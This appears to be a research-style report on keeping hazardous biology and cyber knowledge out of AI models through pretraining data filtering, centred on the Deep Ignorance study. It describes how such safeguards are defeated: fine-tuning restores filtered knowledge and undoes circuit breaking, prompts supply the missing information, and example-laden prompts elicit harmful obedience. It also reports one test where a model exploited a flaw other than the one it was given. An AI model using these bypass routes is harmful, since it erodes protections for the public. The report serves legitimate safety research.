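SRE-Bench gives another reason for doubt. Astra solved nearly all of its private programs, which include network protocols and firmware (the software built into devices), by examining and probing what it had been given. If a model can work out how an undocumented device behaves, it has less need of the manual. It still needs a copy of the software or access to the device, and many outsiders have neither. The layout and settings of a particular plant aren't in any public text, so an attacker would have to get them from the plant.

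Cooling Tower is weak evidence for general claims about industrial systems. Its builders had to choose equipment they could obtain and understand, so a real plant with thirty-year-old controllers could be much harder to attack. The results so far show only that models have failed for other reasons and that one later succeeded.

### Why cyber text is hard to filter

OpenAI guards against misuse of Astra mainly by training it to refuse harmful requests, monitoring its use and limiting who can use its most advanced abilities. In tests with prompts designed to get round refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. These measures don't carry over to open-weight models. In AISI's 2025 tests, open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the leading models on cyber tasks. Haigh now estimates the lag at 4 to 6 months and expects open models comparable to Astra during 2027.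 A developer of such a model might therefore prefer to keep knowledge of cyber attacks out of the training data.

Removing virology from the training data is at least feasible, because the subject is fairly separate and most users never need it. O'Brien and colleagues removed much of it with little loss elsewhere. Security has no comparable boundary. A page that explains how a program mishandles memory can help readers fix the mistake or exploit it. Most security fixes look like any other change to the code, and a guide to spotting intruders has to describe what intruders do. If a developer removes only the openly offensive pages, the model still learns the programming and defensive knowledge from which it can work out an attack. Removing that knowledge too would make the model a worse programmer and less useful to defenders.

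OpenAI has the same difficulty with the checks it runs while people use Astra. It warns that the checks may interrupt legitimate work, including defensive security and tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the limits will also keep agencies and businesses from some work on their own weaknesses. These checks can use the conversation and the user's history, whereas a pretraining filter has only the document, at a stage when nobody knows who will use what the model learns from it.

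A model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends, gives a rough idea of what filtering could achieve. OpenAI first tested Astra on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in a browser component, and Astra scored 100%. OpenAI suspects that memory inflated this score. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, but recalled a different one from its training and exploited that instead. OpenAI then collected 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's cutoff, so the training data lacked information about them, just as if a perfect filter had removed it.

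Astra scored 39% on the newer flaws, according to OpenAI's tables. The drop from 100% may overstate the role of memory, because the newer score may follow a stricter rule. The older test gives full marks for a flaw if any of five attempts succeeds completely, and partial marks otherwise. Astra still did far better than Sol on the newer flaws, and during the test it found and used two that nobody had reported. Removing the records of particular flaws would probably weaken a model somewhat but leave it able to find others. The test doesn't show what a much broader filter would do, because the cutoff removes none of the older code, courses and flaw reports that Astra learned its general methods from.

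To measure how much useful ability a broader filter would remove, a developer could train two models on corpora that differ only in their security text, then compare them at ordinary programming, repairing flaws, and attacking systems that neither corpus describes. The filter would be worth using if it reduced the ability to attack much more than the other two. The developer should compare the models after reinforcement learning, because a model that practises on automatically marked exercises could learn much of what the filter removed.

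## Deliberate filtering: the Deep Ignorance models

Developers can remove hazardous text before training instead of relying on it being rare. A fair test of this approach compares versions of the same model trained on filtered and unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues, from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, trained such models from scratch for *Deep Ignorance* (released in 2025 and published at a conference in 2026). The unfiltered model's only safeguard was the accidental rarity of hazardous text, so comparing it with the filtered models shows how much deliberate removal adds.

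The researchers wanted a safeguard for open-weight models because a few hundred steps of fine-tuning can undo the usual ones. They expected that knowledge a model had never learned would be harder to bring out than knowledge it had been trained to withhold.

### How the filter chose documents

The WMDP-Bio team, which built the proxy benchmark for biology, had also collected 24,453 scientific papers related to biological threats and 66,360 on general biology. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, read about 15,000 of the threat-related papers and list technical terms that rarely appear in everyday text. The model then checked whether each term on its own was relevant to biological risk. The researchers kept a term only if threat-related papers accounted for at least 40% of its uses, which left 6,178 terms.

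The filter flagged any document that contained at least two of these terms. Searching for words takes little computation on ordinary processors, which made it practical for a corpus of 410 million documents. In a test on labelled papers and rewritten versions of them, the list caught 98% of the threat-related documents. But when the test included ordinary web pages, 56% of the flagged documents were unrelated to threats. Some of the terms, such as "bioinformatics" and "memory B cells", are common in ordinary medical research.

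A second stage could restore some of the harmless documents that had been flagged. The researchers trained a small classifier, based on ModernBERT, on about 198,000 labelled documents. They also had a model rewrite scientific papers as lectures, exams and articles to use as training examples, since dangerous details might appear outside papers. The classifier scored each flagged document from 0 to 1, and the filter removed it if any part scored above 0.0105. Because this threshold was so low, the filter kept a flagged document only if the classifier detected almost no sign of a threat.

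The Deep Ignorance models each have 6.9 billion parameters and were trained on 550 billion tokens in two phases. The first phase used 500 billion tokens of English web text, and the second used 50 billion tokens that included more science and question-answering. The strong filter used only the list of terms in both phases, removing 8.42% of the documents in the first (about 35 million) and 9.36% in the second. The weak filter was the same in the first phase but used the classifier in the second, where it removed 4.96%. Because every model trained on the same number of tokens, the filtered models saw some of their remaining text more than once.

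Building and applying the filter took only 0.83% of the computing power used to train the model, even when the classifier ran in both phases.

### What the unfiltered model learned

The unfiltered model scored 52.8% on WMDP-Bio, where guessing among the four options would give 25%. It reached this score by training on web pages, Wikipedia and openly available papers, without a special collection of hazardous documents. This initially seems to be strong evidence against relying on accidental rarity for protection, because the model was small and had trained on far less text than commercial models use.

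The researchers wanted a high score to test their filters against, so they included more science in the second phase of training than a comparable public recipe does. They stopped training once the model passed 50%. Academic papers supplied about 11 billion tokens, or 2% of the total. A developer who wanted a better scientific assistant might also add more science.

WMDP-Bio also has a serious flaw, because someone who knew no biology could score 46% by always choosing the longest answer. O'Brien and colleagues gave three other language models the answer options without the questions, and the models scored between 50% and 55%. A score of 52.8% could therefore come almost entirely from patterns in how people wrote the options.

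The researchers made two corrected sets from the 1,273 questions. For the first, they removed the 405 questions that all three models had answered correctly without seeing the question, which left 868. The unfiltered model scored 73% on the removed questions and 43% on the rest. For the second, they showed the model each question without its options, and counted the option to which it assigned the highest probability as its answer. They dropped questions that make sense only when the options are visible, such as those with "all of the above" as an answer, which left 1,076. The unfiltered model scored 36% on this set.

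A simple calculation gives a rough idea of how much the model knew. Suppose it knows a share k of the answers and guesses the others at random. Then

accuracy = k + (1 − k)/4, so k = (accuracy − 25%) / 75%

A score of 52.8% on the original benchmark would mean that the model answered 37% of the questions from knowledge rather than by guessing. The corrected sets give 24% and 15%. These figures may be slightly low, since the model could have answered some of the 405 questions that the researchers removed from knowledge too. On this evidence, accidental rarity kept a small model from learning most of the material but did not keep its scores close to chance.

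### What the filters removed

Guessing would give 25% in both WMDP-Bio columns below. General ability is the average of four standard tests covering school and university subjects, common sense and reading.

| Training data | 868 corrected questions | 1,076 questions, options hidden | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.0% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
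| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Classifier in both phases | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

The filtered models did about as well as guessing when the answer options were hidden. They scored higher when the options were visible, either because some knowledge survived the filtering or because the corrected questions still contain clues. On those 868 questions, the weak filter removed half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing, and the strong filter removed 42%.

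Weaker skill at multiple-choice tests does not alone explain the filtered models' lower scores on WMDP-Bio. When researchers gave the unfiltered and weakly filtered models nearly 99,000 practice questions on other subjects, both models' scores rose by about two percentage points, so the gap between them stayed the same.

Filtering did little harm to performance on the general tests. The strong filter lowered scores on the subject exams by 1.7 points, and the weak filter barely lowered them. The weakly filtered model's higher average comes mainly from a test of predicting the last word of a passage, where it scored seven points above the unfiltered model. In another measurement the gap was only about two points, so the result does not establish that filtering improves models' reading ability.

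These tests could easily miss a loss that matters to specialists. Many WMDP-Bio questions are about ordinary virology and genetics, so a model that scores lower on them is also less useful to a vaccine researcher.

The filters probably removed far more than they needed to. The researchers also built a version in which the classifier removed only documents that scored above 0.5, the usual threshold. This version removed 0.94% of the documents in the first phase, while the strong filter removed 8.42%. If the classifier was accurate at that threshold, about nine in ten of the documents that the strong filter removed were harmless. Even so, 0.94% of 410 million is almost four million documents, which suggests that there is a lot of text related to this subject even though it is a small share of the web.

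In EleutherAI's summary of the project, O'Brien and colleagues conclude that developers should worry more about filtering too little than too much, because removing nearly a tenth of the training documents barely reduced the models' performance. That conclusion is reasonable for a general-purpose assistant, but a model intended for biologists would need a more precise filter.

### Teaching the knowledge back

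To test whether fine-tuning could add the missing knowledge to an open-weight version, O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models on the threat-related papers for 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. They compared these models with an unfiltered one protected by circuit breaking, a method that trains a finished model to disrupt its processing of hazardous subjects.

Circuit breaking failed after a small amount of fine-tuning, even on Wikipedia text unrelated to threats, so a user could remove this safeguard by accident. The Wikipedia text did not have this effect on the filtered models. Fine-tuning on the threat-related papers did raise their scores, but they still scored lower than the unfiltered model had before any fine-tuning. The researchers reported a more than tenfold improvement over earlier safeguards.

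This was a demanding test in one respect, because the WMDP-Bio questions came from the same kind of papers as the training material. Someone trying to restore the knowledge would rarely have material that matched their goal so closely.

In the University of Oxford's *Study finds filtered data stops openly-available AI models from performing dangerous tasks*, Stephen Casper, one of the researchers, says that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", even after further training. That is stronger than the results support, since the model's scores rose during fine-tuning and could have risen further with more of it. In its summary, EleutherAI more cautiously describes the models as resistant to tampering, and says that the team does not expect filtering to withstand an unlimited amount of good data.

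The limited supply of such data is the most important connection between filtering and rarity. O'Brien and colleagues point out that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms, and that anyone able to run a hundred steps could run thousands more at little extra cost. Computing power is therefore a weak barrier, and the need for good training documents may be a stronger one. Creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and O'Brien and colleagues estimate that assembling a suitable collection could take tens of thousands of dollars and a lot of expert help. Hazardous material might be harder to collect than these papers, which the benchmark's creators chose because they were fairly harmless.

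So the rarity of hazardous text still partly protects a filtered model, because anyone who wants to teach it the missing knowledge has to find the documents, recognise which are useful and gather enough of them. O'Brien and colleagues hope that this will stop people who have little data, but they acknowledge that nobody knows how the effort of collecting documents relates to what a model learns from them. Search agents and synthetic data could both reduce that effort. A filter can also reduce it, because it sorts the relevant documents from hundreds of millions of others. The team released its models and code but withheld the documents that the filter had removed.

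Similar doubts apply to models trained on genetic sequences instead of prose. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, found that fine-tuning one such model could quickly restore part of an ability its developers had tried to exclude.

### Supplying the text, and supplying false text

Filtering offers much less protection when the model can read the missing information. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the summaries of threat-related papers. Experts would know the answers, but other people would find the questions hard without the summary and easy with it. The filtered models did little better than guessing in the closed-book version, but almost as well as the unfiltered model in the open-book version, which included the summary.

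The small remaining gap may mean that background knowledge helps a model use a text. If so, filtering might matter more with long technical papers, which assume knowledge of the field, than with short summaries that state the answer. However, a 6.9-billion-parameter model that had lost most of its knowledge of the subject could still understand the summaries, and larger models understand text better.

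Circuit breaking did better than filtering when the prompt contained the answer. Models with circuit breaking still tended to fail on the biology questions. The two methods therefore complement each other, since filtering resists fine-tuning and circuit breaking makes it harder for a model to use information in its prompt. No defence the researchers tested held up against a combination of different kinds of attack.

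The researchers also tried to replace the missing knowledge with errors. They used Claude to rewrite the threat-related papers in two ways, one with mistakes that a non-expert would not notice and the other with drastic changes and constant references to school biology. They added these documents to the second phase of training because they expected a model trained on errors to be harder to correct than one with no training on the subject.

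The false documents slightly slowed relearning on the multiple-choice questions, but in most other tests they made no difference or raised the model's score. The model is unlikely to have learned true facts from text that was wrong throughout. The researchers suspect that the documents made it more familiar with biological language, which helped it exploit clues in the questions. They also think that Claude's errors did not form a consistent false picture, because it had rewritten each document separately. This is another reason to distrust small changes in WMDP-Bio scores, since a model can improve on the test by training on false text about biology.

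Filtering seems to work better for removing facts than for preventing bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another team had trained without toxic text, and found them only slightly harder than unfiltered models to fine-tune into obeying harmful requests. Prompts containing examples of bad behaviour were more effective at eliciting it from the filtered models. Their explanation is that a precise technical fact comes from a few documents, whereas a model needs no special knowledge to be rude or to attempt what it is told.

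### What companies have done

Anthropic ran a similar experiment at about the same time. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) tried to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They had no labelled documents, so they used Claude to write harmful and harmless examples, then compared several ways of telling them apart. Asking Claude 3.5 Sonnet directly was the most accurate but would have been too expensive to run on a whole corpus. A much smaller fine-tuned model was almost as accurate.

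The comparison predicted poorly how the filters would perform on real text, which the Anthropic researchers discovered only by training a model on the filtered corpus. When they used the small classifier and Claude together, the resulting model did slightly better on the hazardous questions than one trained without any filter. The researchers suggest that real web documents differ too much from the invented ones on which Claude had done so well.

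The small classifier worked better alone. It reduced the score on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss on other tests. The company describes this as a 33% reduction because guessing accounts for 25 of the original 33.7 points:

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 33%

By the same measure, O'Brien and colleagues' weak filter achieved 50% on the 868 corrected questions. The comparison is rough because Anthropic covered more subjects, used a different model and did not remove the flawed questions. Anthropic also did not report whether fine-tuning could restore the knowledge.

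OpenAI has said less about its filtering. According to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), the company says it filtered harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", from the training data for gpt-oss, its open-weight model. It reused earlier filters, and Fortune reports hints that it had also filtered the data for GPT-4o. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, a co-author of *Deep Ignorance*, told the magazine that companies are secretive about filtering, partly to protect themselves from competitors and copyright claims. O'Brien and colleagues note that no developer has explained how its filter works, how much text it removed and how much difference that made. If gpt-oss lacks some biological knowledge, outsiders therefore can't tell whether filtering is the cause.

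Newer open-weight models differ in what their developers filtered. Reflection AI removed personal data and sexual content from the training text for its Beam model, but mentions detecting individual harms only as a future plan. Moonshot AI removed cyber-related material from the training text and practice exercises for Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, this version scored 81.0% on the company's own test of finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar model without the restrictions. Nobody has independently verified these figures. Even with the restrictions, K3.1 Pro did better than Moonshot's previous model, so one round of general improvement outweighed the filter's effect.

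O'Brien (2026), *Deep Ignorance*'s lead author, now worries that companies rely too much on filtering. He writes that filtering is not enough for open-weight models, because people can fine-tune them on the missing material or put it in the prompt, and that his paper may have painted "a too rosy picture". He had played down these risks in 2025 because a chatbot seemed to add little for a person who already had a search tool. He now thinks he based that view on the chatbots available that summer. He can program, but agents that run his experiments around the clock still help him a great deal.

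O'Brien wants open-weight developers to invest in models that cannot learn the hazardous material or reason about it when someone supplies it. No one knows how to build such a model. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the biosecurity researcher Steph Guerra says it is unclear whether tamper-resistant safeguards will ever be possible. She recommends adding obstacles at every stage of an attack, including screening orders for synthetic DNA.

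### Filtering words instead of documents

When an otherwise harmless page contains one hazardous sentence, a filter that works on whole documents must either keep the sentence or discard the entire page. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, point to GPT-2, which picked up some French from phrases quoted in English documents. A document-level filter meant to remove French would probably have classified most of those pages as English and kept them.

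Rathi and Radford therefore filtered individual tokens. They tried to remove medical knowledge, as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge, while keeping related biology. A classifier marked the medical words and phrases in each document, using context to distinguish, for example, a virus that causes disease from a computer virus. In one version, the language model could read the marked tokens but did not learn to predict them. In another, a placeholder replaced them.

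The researchers trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. For each filtered model, they calculated how much computing power an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. For the largest model, hiding the marked tokens had the same effect as cutting computing power by a factor of 7,000, compared with a factor of about 30 for removing whole documents. For the same loss of medical ability, filtering tokens also did less damage to the model's biology ability than removing documents, though it still did some.

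Filtering tokens also made the model easier to control. After refusal training, the model with hidden tokens refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, despite its lack of medical knowledge, with no noticeable rise in refusals of other requests. The model trained on filtered documents had trouble telling medical requests from harmless ones, and refused the harmless ones nearly as often.

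Both kinds of filter had a greater effect on larger models. Rathi and Radford measured this effect by comparing filtered and unfiltered models of the same size. Larger filtered models still learn more medicine than smaller ones, but they fall further behind their unfiltered counterparts, which improve faster with size. This is consistent with the evidence that larger models learn rarer facts.

### What a larger model could learn from the leftovers

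An imperfect filter makes knowledge rare without making it absent. O'Brien and colleagues' list of terms missed about 2% of the threat-related documents in their test. If it missed the same share of the documents containing a particular detail, one copy in 50 would remain, so a detail that appeared in 1,000 documents would now appear in 20. On the trend for BLOOM's trivia answers, where each tenfold change is worth about 10 percentage points, recall would fall by

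10 · log₁₀(50) ≈ 17 points

Under Gu and colleagues' power law, the lowest frequency at which a model learns a fact is proportional to M^(−1.152), where M is the model's size. A model 50^(1/1.152), or about 30, times as large would therefore offset a fiftyfold cut in frequency. A filter of this quality would keep the detail from a 7-billion-parameter model that could only just have learned it without the filter, but perhaps not from a 200-billion-parameter model.

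The power law is rough, and the 2% comes from papers similar to those the researchers used to build the list. A plain-language forum post or a non-English page might contain none of the listed terms. The filter could also remove every copy of one detail and hardly any of another.

Research on filters that remove low-quality text gives another reason for caution. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) finds that sufficiently large models can extract useful information even from very noisy data. If that also applies to hazardous subjects, a large model could learn from a few poor documents that a small one would ignore. The paper also suggests that developers with plenty of computing power and a shortage of text gain little from strict quality filters. They may therefore face commercial pressure to keep more of the web, even though safety filtering requires removing some of it.

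A more capable model might not need the material the filter missed. A reader of O'Brien's original announcement objected that a model could work out the removed knowledge from the physics, chemistry and biology it needs for other purposes, and that preventing this would mean crippling it. The high scores on virology troubleshooting, which probably depend heavily on general reasoning, make this objection more plausible. The models in *Deep Ignorance* were too small to test it.

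### Accidental rarity compared with filtering

| | Accidental rarity | Filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets it | Nobody. It depends on what people publish and what developers happen to collect | The developer, who chooses the terms, the classifier and the threshold |
| Whether it can be measured | Only roughly, and only in public corpora | Yes, by training a model with and without the filter, but few developers publish the results |
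| Larger models | Learn rarer facts | Learn more from what the filter missed, though they fall further behind unfiltered models of the same size |
| Web search | Protects little once an agent finds the right page | Protects little, for the same reason |
| Training the next model | Can disappear when the corpus changes, without anyone noticing | Can be repeated, if the developer keeps the filter up to date |
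| Fine-tuning by users | Protects only facts that the model failed to learn, if good documents are hard to find | Protects more facts, on the same condition |
| Cost to legitimate science | No text is lost, but models know little about obscure harmless subjects either | Useful biology is lost, and about one document in 12 with the strong filter |

Filtering is better than rarity in most rows because someone chooses what to remove and can check the result. It is no better than rarity against web search, and it mainly disadvantages researchers in the filtered subject. A company that runs its own model can reduce that disadvantage by giving approved users the missing texts. The developer of an open-weight model cannot approve its users, so virologists who download a filtered model get the same gaps as everyone else.

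A newer method might avoid part of this drawback. AE Studio (2026), a company that worked with Anthropic researchers, describes training a single model that stores knowledge of subjects such as advanced virology in separate modules. The developer could remove these before releasing the weights and, presumably, keep the complete model for approved scientists. AE Studio says that one such model matched several models trained separately, and that the removed knowledge stayed out when simulated attackers tried to train it back in. These claims come from a press release, and deleting a module, like filtering a document, leaves the source text available to anyone who can find it.
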